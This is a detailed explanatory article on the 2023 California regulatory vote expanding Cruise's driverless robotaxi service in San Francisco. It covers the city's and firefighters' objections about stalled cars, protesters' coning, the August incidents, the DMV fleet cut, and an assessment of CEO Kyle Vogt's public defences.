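# Kyle Vogt and the 2023 San Francisco fight over Cruise robotaxi expansion

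## Who was Kyle Vogt, and what did the August 2023 vote allow?

Kyle Vogt is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and then, in 2013, the self-driving car company Cruise. He grew up in Kansas and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in his third year to join the start-up that became Twitch. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and let it run largely as a separate company. Vogt handed the chief executive's job to a General Motors executive in 2018, took it back at the end of 2021, and resigned in November 2023.

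In the summer of 2023, Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were both running robotaxis, which have no human driver, in San Francisco. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses passenger service, voted 3-1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. The city's transport agencies, fire chief and police officers' union had fought the expansion. Driverless cars were already carrying passengers in the city by day and by night before the vote, and a different agency had given them permission to be on the streets.

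### Who controlled what

That agency was the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads. According to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, state law makes the DMV responsible for setting the testing, equipment and performance standards needed for safe operation. The DMV also approves each company's operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which its cars may operate. To carry the public, a company also needs a CPUC permit, which lapses automatically if the DMV suspends the company's DMV permit.

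When the CPUC wrote its rules for paid driverless service in 2020, it turned this split into a distinction between "vehicle safety" and "passenger safety". The commission explained the distinction most clearly in a later case, in its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024). The DMV would decide whether the car could drive, and the CPUC would review how the company protected its riders, which the company had to describe in a Passenger Safety Plan. Among other conditions, the DMV requires that the manufacturer has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe, so the company's own judgment is part of the process from the first step.

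The city could neither grant nor withhold a permit. The CPUC told local officials that they could enforce the state Vehicle Code and their own ordinances, but that it would not delegate its authority to them. In its application for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) replied that it mostly lacked even this power. When the police cite a driver for a moving violation, the driver signs a notice to appear in court, and software can't sign the notice or appear. An officer could leave a parking ticket on the car, and a red-light camera could generate a citation by mail. Beyond that, the city could file objections with the state.

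### What Cruise could do before and after

The CPUC (2023) described the earlier permissions when it announced the vote. Some involved a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over the controls.

| Type of Cruise ride | Before 10 August 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, no safety driver | Part of San Francisco, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All of San Francisco, any hour |
| Free, no safety driver | All of San Francisco, any hour | No change |
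| Paid, with a safety driver | All of San Francisco, any hour | No change |

The vote expanded Waymo's formal rights more than Cruise's, since Waymo previously could not charge for driverless rides at all. Cruise's new permit covered speeds up to 35 miles per hour, excluded extreme weather such as heavy fog or smoke, and set no limit on the number of cars. At the time, Cruise ran about 300 robotaxis by day, giving free rides, and 100 at night, according to the Associated Press report in Transport Topics, *San Francisco Approves Waymo, Cruise Operation 24/7*.

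The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine and the city disagreed about whether the vote expanded Cruise's service or only let it charge fares. In *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), the firm's lawyers took the second view and wrote that the city would have to explain why fares alone would lead to more service. The city answered that the vote had tripled Cruise's hours of commercial service, from eight a day to 24, and with them the miles its cars might drive. That comparison is loose, because the cars were already driving during the day without charging fares. The city's other point seems much stronger. A company has little reason to run thousands of cars that cannot earn money, and Vogt had told investors two weeks before the vote that he wanted a fleet of about that size. Once the limit on fares was gone, no CPUC rule prevented it.

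### From the application to the vote

The DMV approved citywide, round-the-clock operation for Cruise on 15 December 2022. The next day Cruise asked the CPUC for the same approval by "advice letter", a filing in which a company that already holds a permit describes a change and asks for approval, with no evidentiary hearing. Under the CPUC's general rules, this is a quick and simplified review for requests that should be neither controversial nor important as policy. San Francisco later argued that the Cruise request was plainly both. The CPUC maintained that it had expressly chosen the advice letter for driverless service in its 2020 decision, a position it spelled out when Los Angeles raised the same complaint about Waymo.

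Two city transport agencies and the Mayor's Office of Disability filed a protest in January 2023, citing cars that had stalled in traffic or got in the way of firefighters. They did not ask the state to ban the service. They wanted it to grow in stages:

- The CPUC would create measures of driverless readiness and publish the results for at least 30 days before any expansion.
- Cruise would stay out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours.
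- The fleet would grow only by set increments.

Cruise replied on 1 February that these were policy objections to matters the commission had already settled, and that the cars' technical performance was the DMV's business.

CPUC staff agreed with Cruise on the procedure. Under the commission's rules, a protest may not reopen an earlier order or rest purely on policy objections, so staff downgraded the city's protest to a "response". The commission still discussed the city's arguments at some length. But any objection that amounted to saying the 2020 rules were not good enough belonged in a separate rulemaking with its own timetable, while the permit went ahead under the existing rules.

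On 11 May staff published a draft resolution that approved everything Cruise had asked for. They could have decided the request themselves, but sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns. The commissioners postponed the vote twice, in June and July. Curry (2023) reported in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* that a commissioner had requested the second delay and that the CPUC would not explain why.

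The delay allowed time for a four-hour conference on 7 August about how the cars behaved around emergency crews. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma presided, and at least three of her colleagues attended. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told them that the robotaxis were "still not ready for prime time". But the commission held the conference as part of the separate rulemaking, and the city later complained that none of the evidence formally entered the review of Cruise's request. The resolution that commissioners voted on three days after the conference did not address what Nicholson had told them.

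Public comment at the 10 August meeting lasted six and a half hours, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. Several blind speakers wanted the service, but several wheelchair users opposed it because the cars could not accommodate them. The Teamsters and the California Labor Federation also opposed it, while two union locals that had signed labour agreements with Cruise were in favour.

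Commission president Alice Reynolds voted yes, as did Darcie Houck and John Reynolds. Shiroma voted no, and Karen Douglas was absent for a reason the commission did not disclose. Houck asked staff to report in three months with options for limiting the number of cars or suspending the programs if interference with traffic and emergency crews got worse. Vogt called the result "a huge milestone for the AV industry".

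### Why the majority said yes

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains the commission's reasoning, which was narrower than the public argument. Staff checked whether Cruise's updated Passenger Safety Plan covered everything on the list in the 2020 rules, and whether its methods were a reasonable way to protect passengers in the larger service. The list includes how riders identify the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, how the company handles hostile people in or around the car, and whether all of this works for disabled passengers. It contains no measure of how often a car stalls or blocks a fire engine.

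The CPUC acknowledged that its 2020 decision had set no criteria for driving performance and no threshold that a company must pass to get a permit. At that time, it had declined to prescribe targets and had required reports instead. It considered driving ability the DMV's responsibility, and the DMV had already approved operation throughout the city at all hours. The CPUC therefore would "neither modify" the DMV-approved domain "nor set limits on fleet size".

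In the same resolution, the commission called the stalls and the encounters with firefighters hazardous and wrote that it remained concerned about risks "known and unknown" as fleets grew. It kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke the permit. But it did not consider the city's incident reports sufficient grounds for a different decision. It called them "anecdotes" and invited the city to help design better data collection.

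This is the weakest part of the resolution, because the commission was in effect faulting the city for lacking records that the commission had never required Cruise to keep. The companies did not have to report or even track most of these incidents, so the city relied on 911 calls and whatever its employees and the public sent in. The commission conceded that its own reporting rules might not give it enough information to evaluate emerging safety problems.

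### Shiroma's dissent

Shiroma thought the commission did not yet know enough to vote. She did not oppose robotaxis, and she did not mainly dispute the reading of the 2020 rules. She asked for a delay until 1 November so that Cruise and Waymo could explain why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews and what they would do about it. She considered this reasonable given the companies' financial backing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023).

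She rejected the word "anecdotal" and asked how supporters of an immediate vote would feel if a relative were trapped in a burning building. She also called the finding that the companies had a good safety record "short-sighted". She said the fact that nobody had yet been hurt or killed did not settle the matter, according to *The California Public Utilities Commission Oks Driverless Expansion Despite Incomplete Safety Record* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the expansion.

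She argued that nothing in the Vehicle Code stopped the CPUC from gathering facts or making suggestions about safety, whatever the DMV had decided. San Francisco built on this in its rehearing application, saying that the DMV's approval set the limit on what the CPUC could allow but did not require it to allow all of it. The statute on passenger carriers names public safety among its purposes, and the DMV's approval was by then eight months old.

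A state appeals court sided with the CPUC majority on 14 January 2025, when it upheld Waymo's companion permit, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reported. The judges found it reasonable for the CPUC to focus on passengers and rely on the DMV's greater expertise, and they noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision, according to the summary in Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. They would have reversed the commission only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusions, and the safety record they reviewed was Waymo's. The ruling makes it hard to argue that the CPUC's method was unlawful, but it doesn't show whether Cruise's cars were ready. CPUC staff used the same method in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), approving a larger Waymo service area under the 2020 decision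 after another updated Passenger Safety Plan.

### John Reynolds and Cruise

John Reynolds, who cast one of the three yes votes, was a former Cruise lawyer. He worked at the CPUC from 2013 and was interim chief of staff to Shiroma in 2018. He became managing counsel at Cruise in 2019, and Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to the commission in December 2021, according to his official CPUC biography, *Commissioner John Reynolds*. He left Cruise in January 2022, according to Oreskovic (2023), who called the vote "seemingly tainted" in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*. Consumer Watchdog argued that he should have recused himself.

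Reynolds answered that he had stayed out of votes on self-driving cars for his first year and that enough time had passed. He said he was now using his familiarity with the technology in the public's interest, and described his new role as "consumer advocate". He appears to have been right about the law. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act of 1974, told Mission Local that the prohibition on voting lasted only one year.

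It is harder to say whether Reynolds should have voted. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had helped Cruise advise the CPUC when it was beginning to develop the rules he was now applying. At the meeting he argued that safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the rules could not change without a lengthy rulemaking, which is close to what Cruise had written in February. But CPUC staff had made the same argument in the draft, and Houck and Alice Reynolds also relied on the companies' compliance with existing rules, so his vote can be explained without his old job. Had he stepped aside, the count would have been two to one, with two of the five commissioners not voting.

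The complaint came up again in November 2023, after the CPUC had suspended Cruise's permit. The Teamsters (2023) called on him to resign because he had been the company's lawyer for years. He was still on the commission in October 2024, when it denied Los Angeles a rehearing on Waymo.

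## What did the city, firefighters and protesters object to?

In 2023, the city complained mainly that driverless cars made unplanned stops in traffic, where they might need human help to move. It also complained that the cars blocked firefighters, police and ambulance crews or drove into areas where those crews were working. Few of the objections that year were about robotaxis hitting people. Street protesters shared the city's complaints, but many would have opposed the cars even if they had driven perfectly.

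### How a stopped car blocks a street

When the software can't find a safe way forward, it stops the car, sometimes in the middle of a traffic lane. Cruise considered this safe and appropriate. City officials disagreed in SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a January filing from the agency that runs San Francisco's buses and trains. They wrote that avoiding a crash by stopping doesn't prove the car drove safely if its own behaviour created the danger.

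Remote assistance staff then advise the car, and if that fails, the company sends someone to drive it away. Cruise told the CPUC on 7 August 2023 that it had counted 177 of these retrievals, which took 14 minutes on average. San Francisco pointed out that Cruise had not explained when it started timing them, and that the figure left out stops which staff had cleared remotely.

A human driver blocking the way can move as soon as an officer waves. With a driverless car, the officer has to phone the company or talk to a remote adviser through the car's window, as Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) explained to the commissioners in *CPUC Status Conference*. Darius Luttropp, the Fire Department's deputy chief of operations, said that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. A traffic officer directing a whole intersection can't safely leave to talk about one car. After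 reviewing sample incidents, both companies admitted that their remote advisers had made mistakes.

Stopped cars disrupt buses and trains most, because transit vehicles often can't steer around them. On 23 September 2022, five Cruise cars stopped together on Mission Street and held up a bus with 45 riders for at least 13 minutes. A week later, a Cruise car nearly collided with a train carrying about 140 people and stopped across the tracks, blocking both directions for about seven minutes. SFMTA thought a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train through.

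### The Fire Department's case

Firefighters recorded their encounters with driverless cars on forms headed "Unusual Occurrence". By June 2023 they had changed the heading to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023), which published the reports. The reports cover both companies' cars.

A Cruise car rolled towards firefighters and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street in January 2023. The Fire Department gave the date as 22 January and the transport agency as 21 January. A firefighter shouted at the car and banged on its hood, but it stopped only after the firefighter smashed a window. On 14 July, another Cruise car stood at Post and Larkin streets as Truck 5 approached a burning apartment building with people inside. The car blocked both places where the crew could have set up the truck's ladder, and it did not move during the 30 seconds they waited.

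Waymo's cars caused similar trouble. On 5 June one stopped outside a fire station on Powell Street and trapped Engine 2 inside during a serious emergency call. A firefighter wrote that the Waymo employee who tried to move the car was "flustered" and needed more than two minutes.

Fire Chief Nicholson argued that delays which hardly matter to other drivers are serious for her crews. She told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute, and that blocking an engine could lead to more harm to the people in the building and to the firefighters. She also objected that the cars distracted her crews. Kerr reported in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* that Nicholson said her staff could not watch a robotaxi "when we've got ladders to throw", and that it was not their job to "babysit" the companies' vehicles. Some cars had stayed at fire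 scenes for half an hour while company staff made suggestions.

On the evening of 26 April, a Cruise car stopped behind a fire truck on Pine Street, and the crew had to leave their work and pound on the car's windows to reach the company. Mission Local (2023) published a firefighter's account, in which a Cruise employee apologised for the "inconvenience". The firefighter replied that if someone had needed rescuing, it could have been a matter of life and death.

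Nicholson was describing a risk, with little recorded harm to point to. When Mission Local published the first batch of reports in May, no driverless car had run over a firefighter, and no fire victim had suffered because of one. Cruise's head of government affairs, Prashanthi Rao Raman, responded that the company's cars had driven more than 3 million miles safely. That doesn't really address Nicholson's concern, since a car can avoid every collision and still block a fire engine from leaving its station.

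The Fire Department's reports cover only driverless cars, so they can't show whether human drivers get in the way more or less often per mile. Human drivers do it too, and the city reminded the CPUC that they pay a $490 fine for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle.

### What the counts can and cannot show

The city relied on three counts.

| Count | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 92 unplanned stops | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | 911 calls |
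| Almost 600 incidents of all kinds | June 2022 to June 2023 | Members of the public and city employees |
| About 50 to 55 cases of emergency interference | 2023, up to early August | Written Fire Department reports |

The city's slides for the 7 August conference listed about 50 Fire Department reports for 2023, while Nicholson told the commissioners at the same meeting that there were 55. Nine days later, San Francisco (2023) reported nearly 60, counting from April 2022. By then the city put the broader count at more than 600.

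None of these totals is complete. City officials assumed that the 92 stops were an undercount, because most took place at night, when fewer people were around to see them. They also reported that 88% of the stops were on streets with public transport and 70% on the streets with the worst injury records. Busy streets have more witnesses, which may have raised both percentages.

The city also could not calculate an incident rate, because Cruise had blacked out its mileage in the public versions of its reports. Without the mileage, outsiders could not tell whether the jump in incidents after March 2023 came from worse driving or from more cars. It could also have come from more diligent reporting, as Mission Local noted of the Fire Department's figures.

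The counts also cover both Cruise and Waymo. Cruise accounted for the "large majority" of the 92 stops, but the transport agency warned that Waymo might have had fewer only because it had driven fewer miles.

The city tried to estimate one rate, for collisions with injuries. It used six months of Cruise driving, about 790,000 miles, and concluded that Cruise's rate appeared much higher than the national average for human drivers. The CPUC objected that this was far too little driving to scale up to 100 million miles, and that the national average covers many kinds of road besides city streets. The criticism was fair, and it applied equally to anyone using the same miles to prove that Cruise was safer.

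The city responded to the charge that it relied on "anecdotes" by saying that the companies had the full figures and would not release them. When the CPUC asked how many unexpected stops there had been, Nicholson and colleagues said the city did not know and showed the commissioners a redacted page from Cruise's answers to federal regulators. The city's own counts could not establish how common the problem was, but they were ample evidence that it kept happening, and Cruise could have supplied much of the missing data.

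### Safe Street Rebel and the cones

On 28 July, firefighters at a station on Webster Street put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had driven dangerously close to their truck. A Cruise representative asked them to remove the cone so that staff could move the car remotely. The firefighter in charge left the cone there until a person arrived.

Protesters had already discovered the same trick, which they called coning. Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigned against cars and for public transport, had long used street theatre to get attention. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes two masked members running up to a driverless car, putting a cone on its hood, checking that nobody was inside and leaving on electric bikes. The car's side lights flashed orange, and it stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group did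 this dozens of times in the months around the CPUC vote. Its members would speak only anonymously because they were unsure whether coning was legal. Neither company would explain why a cone stopped its cars.

The group objected mainly that companies were testing their cars in San Francisco without asking residents. It also saw the cars' cameras as a form of surveillance and thought robotaxis would keep streets built around cars, to the detriment of buses and trains. Manissa Maharawal, an American University professor who has studied protests against technology companies in the city, agreed that residents have little say when companies test products there. The city's elected supervisors also had little say, because the state decided on permits.

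Cruise and Waymo replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of miles without killing or critically injuring anyone. This addressed the group's list of near misses but not its complaint about consent, which did not depend on how well the cars drove. Cruise also said that deliberately stopping its cars risked causing congestion. It had a point, because a car stopped by a cone could block traffic and delay the buses that the protesters wanted to protect.

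### The two weeks after the vote

The first incident came on the day of the vote, when a Cruise car stopped diagonally across two lanes at 24th and Valencia streets, in front of a fire crew on a call. *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation for the county transport authority (SFCTA), includes a transcript in which a firefighter asks the remote adviser to turn up the volume and move the car.

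At about 11 p.m. the next day, Friday 11 August, a group of Cruise cars stalled in North Beach, an old neighbourhood with narrow streets. SFist's *Cruise's Robo Traffic Jam* (2023) reported at least six cars and NBC Bay Area reported nearly a dozen, both based on videos posted online. Ten is probably the best figure, since the city used it in both of its legal filings and Oreskovic also gave a figure of about ten. More Cruise cars stalled near the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park. A police officer drove one of them out of the way, but police eventually had to close the street.

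Cruise first blamed the festival, about four miles from North Beach, saying that the crowd had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. A few days later, as KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported, the company said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for instructions, and that other Cruise cars had queued behind it. The cars were moving again after about 15 minutes.

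The second explanation only partly replaced the first, because Cruise still said limited bandwidth had slowed its remote advisers. Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, argued that the original cause hardly mattered if the advisers could not reach the cars in time. City officials asked what would happen in an earthquake or a power cut, when phone networks might fail and the streets would have to be clear. They had received more than 40 reports of incidents involving several Cruise cars at once, over half of them in August.

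The most serious accusation was that two Cruise cars delayed an ambulance on the night of 14 August. A driver had hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets, and the ambulance crew was trying to leave for the hospital. A responder wrote in a Fire Department report, quoted by TurnTo23's *Person dies after 2 driverless cars block ambulance on way to hospital*, that the stationary cars had blocked the only open lanes and that the delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome". The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital.

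Cruise denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance, saying that one had left the scene promptly and the other had stopped to yield, leaving a clear path past it. According to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), the Fire Department's own report also mentioned a police vehicle in another lane that had to be moved before the ambulance could leave. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, later retitled its entry on the case to say that subsequent reports had cleared Cruise. At least one Cruise car was probably standing in the road near the ambulance, but the claim that it contributed to the death is much weaker and should not be treated as established.

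Three days later, on 17 August, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at Turk and Polk streets shortly after 10 p.m. The crash injured the robotaxi's passenger, though apparently not severely. Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light and "was struck by an emergency vehicle", according to *Cruise robotaxi hits San Francisco firetruck* (Hull, 2023). Police said the truck had its lights and siren on, and the city said the Cruise car had failed to yield.

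These accounts may all be accurate, apart from the headline. Cruise described which vehicle hit the other, while the city described which one should have yielded. California law requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle that is using its lights and siren, so the green light did not by itself put the Cruise car in the right.

### The fleet cut

The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the agency had finished investigating what it called "concerning incidents" and the company had taken corrective action. Fortune reported this as an order, but the city described it as a request that Cruise had chosen to follow, though the DMV had the power to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits.

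The new limits were half of Cruise's existing fleet, which KQED reported as 100 cars by day and 300 by night. The Associated Press therefore appears to have reversed the two figures.

The DMV had now limited the size of the fleet, which the CPUC had declined to do eight days earlier. This lends some support to the CPUC's view that the DMV was the right agency to deal with bad driving. But the cut met only part of the city's demands. Cruise could still charge for rides downtown and at rush hour, and the DMV had not said how it would decide when to end the limit. Within days another Cruise car collided with a backhoe after trying to turn left from the centre lane of Gough Street.

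### The city's legal challenge

On 16 August, the day before the fire truck collision, the city asked the CPUC for a stay, which would suspend the new permit while the city prepared a full challenge. It argued that waiting would do Cruise little harm, since the company could keep testing in San Francisco and running its existing paid service. Nicholson said on 17 August that incidents were increasing and that the companies no longer had any incentive "to remain at the table", as Local News Matters (2023) reported.

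On 11 September the city formally asked for a rehearing. It complained about the quick procedure and the neglect of public safety, and said the CPUC had not followed a California law that requires agencies to study a project's possible environmental effects before approving it. The city said that thousands of robotaxis might slow emergency vehicles and draw people away from buses, and that the CPUC had studied neither effect. The commission had called such effects "far too speculative" in 2020. San Francisco replied that the CPUC was letting the service expand to find out what harm it would do, which was the opposite of what the law required.

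In January 2024, *San Francisco Files Lawsuit to Slow Self-Driving Taxi Rollout* (Hope, 2024) reported that City Attorney David Chiu had sued the CPUC. According to *San Francisco Suing California to Limit AVs*, a notice from the insurers' trade group NAMIC, Chiu took the safety argument to a state appeals court and the environmental argument to the California Supreme Court. By then the CPUC had suspended Cruise's permit, so the city's challenge mattered mainly for Waymo.

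## How did Vogt answer his critics?

Vogt mainly argued that people should compare robotaxis with real human drivers instead of expecting them to be perfect. By that comparison, he said, the stalls and traffic jams were minor compared with the gain in safety. He also said that the public had already backed the cars and that Cruise was reporting the safety data politicians wanted. Several of these claims were accurate, but they were mostly about crashes, while most of the city's complaints concerned cars stopping in traffic.

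### What Vogt said in 2023

In March, well before the August vote, Vogt told Wahba (2023) that "humans are so bad at driving" (*The CEO of GM's Cruise thinks driverless cars will rule the road*). In April, according to Fortune (2023), he announced that Cruise had recalled the software in 300 robotaxis after one hit the back of a bus, and said the company had fixed the fault.

In Insider Monkey's *General Motors Company (NYSE:GM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, an analyst asked whether feedback from San Francisco's government might change Cruise's plans there. Vogt replied that the company was focusing on expanding its driverless service in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin.

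Vogt gave investors much more detail on 25 July, 16 days before the vote. He said Cruise was "no longer a science project", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023). He said it had recently run 390 driverless cars at once, and that investors would see "several times this scale within the next six months". An analyst, Chris McNally, asked how many cars it would take to cover a city like San Francisco, and whether Cruise could do it with fewer than 1,000 or 2,000. Vogt said there was room for "several thousand per city at minimum".

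On the night of the vote, Vogt wrote on X that the decision showed California "prioritizes progress over our tragic status quo" (Automotive Dive, 2023). The next day he told Bloomberg TV that San Francisco was a "litmus test" for commercial robotaxis and that there were "no shortcuts", because Cruise had to make its technology robust before putting it on the road (Hetzner, 2023). That night a group of Cruise cars stalled in North Beach.

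Cruise and another of its executives gave the main public explanations for the August incidents. Cruise answered complaints about the North Beach stall on X, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed*. After the fire truck collision six days later, Cruise said in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) that the car had recognised the truck almost immediately. Greg Dieterich, the company's general manager for San Francisco, explained that the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. Cruise also ran newspaper advertisements about how badly humans drive, which made much the same point as Vogt had in March.

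Vogt gave his fullest reply in a September interview with The Washington Post, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Cruise CEO says backlash to driverless cars is 'sensationalism'*. "Anything that we do differently than humans is being sensationalized," he said. He called officials' closer look at some incidents an "appropriate cautionary action" but thought much of the scrutiny was overblown.

On 20 September Vogt gave a 40-minute interview, which SFist called "very friendly", at TechCrunch Disrupt, a conference for start-ups. He said cities should be "rolling out the red carpet" for self-driving cars "if we're serious ...". He added that "we cannot expect perfection" and that there would still be collisions.

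### The double standard

Vogt told the Post that the public had a "double standard". Jalopnik's *Cruise CEO Thinks The Robotaxi Hate Is 'Overblown'* relayed his argument that a human driver who stopped short or veered into a bike lane would attract no attention, but a driverless car that did the same would cause a firestorm. Vogt said that anyone who filmed every intersection would see people speeding, running red lights and rolling through stop signs. "We're surrounded by these hazards," he said.

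Some evidence supported him. When the city tried to show that Cruise injured people more often than human drivers did, the CPUC looked up the four crashes that the calculation seemed to rest on. In three of them, another road user had run into the back of the Cruise car. Three of the cars had a safety driver, and one of those drivers had already taken control. One car was waiting at a red light when an SUV hit it, reversed and hit it again. These descriptions came from the company's side and did not establish who was at fault, but counting such crashes against the software looks like a double standard.

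The remaining crash helps Vogt less. A driverless Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn, and an oncoming Toyota Prius hit it. According to the report to regulators, the Prius was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone and drove straight from a turning lane. The Prius driver apparently drove badly, but the Cruise car had also stopped in a dangerous place, which was what the city kept complaining about.

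The critics' better reply, which didn't depend on humans driving well, was that officers couldn't simply wave a driverless car on or ticket it for a moving violation. Human drivers also mostly make mistakes separately, whereas Cruise's cars relied on the same software and remote staff and could all get stuck together. Some of the videos may have been unfair to Cruise, but they also recorded a new kind of traffic problem.

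### The 15-minute delay

Vogt dismissed the North Beach stall as "a 15-minute traffic delay" and contrasted it with "a massive and quite measurable public benefit". Cruise had supplied the 15-minute figure. InsideEVs put the delay at about 20 minutes, a minor difference.

It was one of many incidents, though. In comments to federal regulators, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) said that by 16 August it had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars. It also said that stalls it had described a year earlier had lasted from minutes to hours.

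Vogt was probably right that for most people stuck behind a robotaxi, the delay was a nuisance worth putting up with if the cars really prevented deaths and injuries. His argument is much weaker for emergencies, as Fire Chief Nicholson had explained to the CPUC, because someone could die if a car blocks a fire engine for fifteen minutes, or even for two.

Vogt said that "no one has ever been seriously hurt" in several million miles of driving. The CPUC had also found that none of the reported incidents had physically harmed passengers or the public. But it warned that minor incidents and near misses "may be important leading indicators" and a reason to act before something serious happened. According to Jalopnik, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had studied self-driving cars thought a worse accident would eventually happen.

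Most of the safety benefit would also come later than the delays, because it depended on a much larger fleet. In July Cruise was giving just over 10,000 rides a week across all its cities, probably too few to noticeably reduce road deaths and injuries even if its cars were as safe as Vogt said. A larger fleet would mean more stalls unless each car stalled less often.

### "The people have spoken"

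At Disrupt, TechCrunch's transportation editor, Kirsten Korosec, asked Vogt about the city attorney's attempt to overturn the permit. He replied that there had been "a democratic process", in which hundreds of people spoke and dozens sent letters of support. He said that far more letters had supported the cars than opposed them, so "I think the people have spoken".

He was right about the letters, as the CPUC's own count shows.

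| Stage | In favour | Conditional support | Concerned or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to Cruise's request, by February 2023 | 39 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments on the CPUC's draft, May 2023 | 27 | 1 | 2 |

The first round drew three critical responses: a protest from San Francisco and letters of concern from Los Angeles's transport department and the California Transit Association. Both cities objected again in May.

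Most of the 39 supporters were organisations. They included four chambers of commerce, three merchants' associations, several technology lobby groups and the self-driving industry's trade association. Groups for blind people and people with spinal injuries also wrote, as did two neighbourhood centres and a charity for the elderly. Only seven letters came from people the CPUC listed without an employer or public office. Neither of the two politicians who wrote in support represented San Francisco.

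The May figure is even less useful as a measure of public opinion. One of the 27 supportive comments came from Cruise, and more than half came from people or groups that had commented in the first round.

Many supporters of the expansion had serious reasons. Automotive Dive reported that one gender-nonconforming speaker at the August hearing said human ride-hail drivers had refused to open the car and left them at the side of the street. Others wanted the independence a driverless car could give them. But Rebecca Miller, who had a visual impairment, asked the commission to vote no because she worried about pedestrians and wanted more affordable transport.

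Hawkins judged in *Robotaxis score a huge victory in California with approval to operate 24/7* that opponents had a slight edge among the hundreds who spoke at the hearing Vogt cited. The hearing therefore doesn't support his claim about what people wanted.

The letters show that Cruise had broad, organised support, but they don't establish that San Franciscans had agreed to the cars, because the writers were not a representative sample of the city and many were based elsewhere. The CPUC, whose members the governor appoints, also didn't decide by the number of letters.

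The city's protest counted as one letter out of 42, but it represented three public agencies. One of them was the county transport authority, whose board consists of San Francisco's elected supervisors. The protest therefore deserves much more weight than a single letter as evidence of what the city's residents had agreed to.

Vogt also appealed to disabled riders. In a 14 September post on X, quoted by Underscore SF (2023), he introduced a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi and called the transport status quo "not only unsafe" but "inaccessible". This partly answered the wheelchair users who had opposed the permit because Cruise's cars could not carry them, though Cruise did not unveil the vehicle until a month after the vote.

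### What Cruise did and didn't report

On 19 September, Representative Nancy Pelosi urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to collect more data on Cruise and Waymo. "That safety data they're asking for, we already do report," Vogt said the next day, according to Mission Local (2023). He added that Cruise complied with all regulations and that the state and federal governments both had its crash data.

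This was a reasonable answer about crashes, since federal rules required companies to report them. The CPUC used those reports to check the city's four injury cases. Cruise had also told the commission about five collisions, none causing injuries, under its permit for paid driverless rides.

Crash reports don't cover a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make companies report how often unplanned stops happened and what effects they had, and to publish the data. The existing rules did not require such reports, and Cruise opposed using its permit request to add the requirement.

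The CPUC found that Cruise had followed the correct procedure when it blacked out parts of its quarterly reports, but put off deciding whether to accept the confidentiality claims. Los Angeles wanted to go further and make companies share live data with cities. The commission had started work on new reporting rules in May.

Vogt could truthfully say that Cruise obeyed the rules, even though outsiders still lacked a reliable count of the stops. The city counted 431 Cruise incidents, while Jalopnik reported 241 since early 2022, including 64 collisions. The two totals probably counted different things. Cruise was in the best position to explain the difference, but its crash reports were not enough to explain it.

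### Fleet size, jobs and leaving San Francisco

Vogt said at Disrupt that he had no specific figures to offer on how many cars Cruise wanted in a city. Mission Local contrasted this with his July remark to investors, which implied at least ten times the roughly 300 cars Cruise then had in San Francisco.

The contrast is fair, but Vogt had offered "several thousand" as an estimate of what a city could absorb, not as a target. Just before giving it, he had told investors there were practical reasons to "ramp up gradually" and that Cruise did not intend to send all its new cars to one city. He had also said publicly before the vote that the round-the-clock rollout would be incremental, according to Freethink's *Cruise driverless cars can now operate 24/7 across San Francisco*. By September the DMV had halved the fleet, so he may not have known how many cars he could run. Still, he could have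 repeated the July estimate with the same caveats. The size of the fleet was one of the city's main worries, and he had been more forthcoming about it with investors than with the public.

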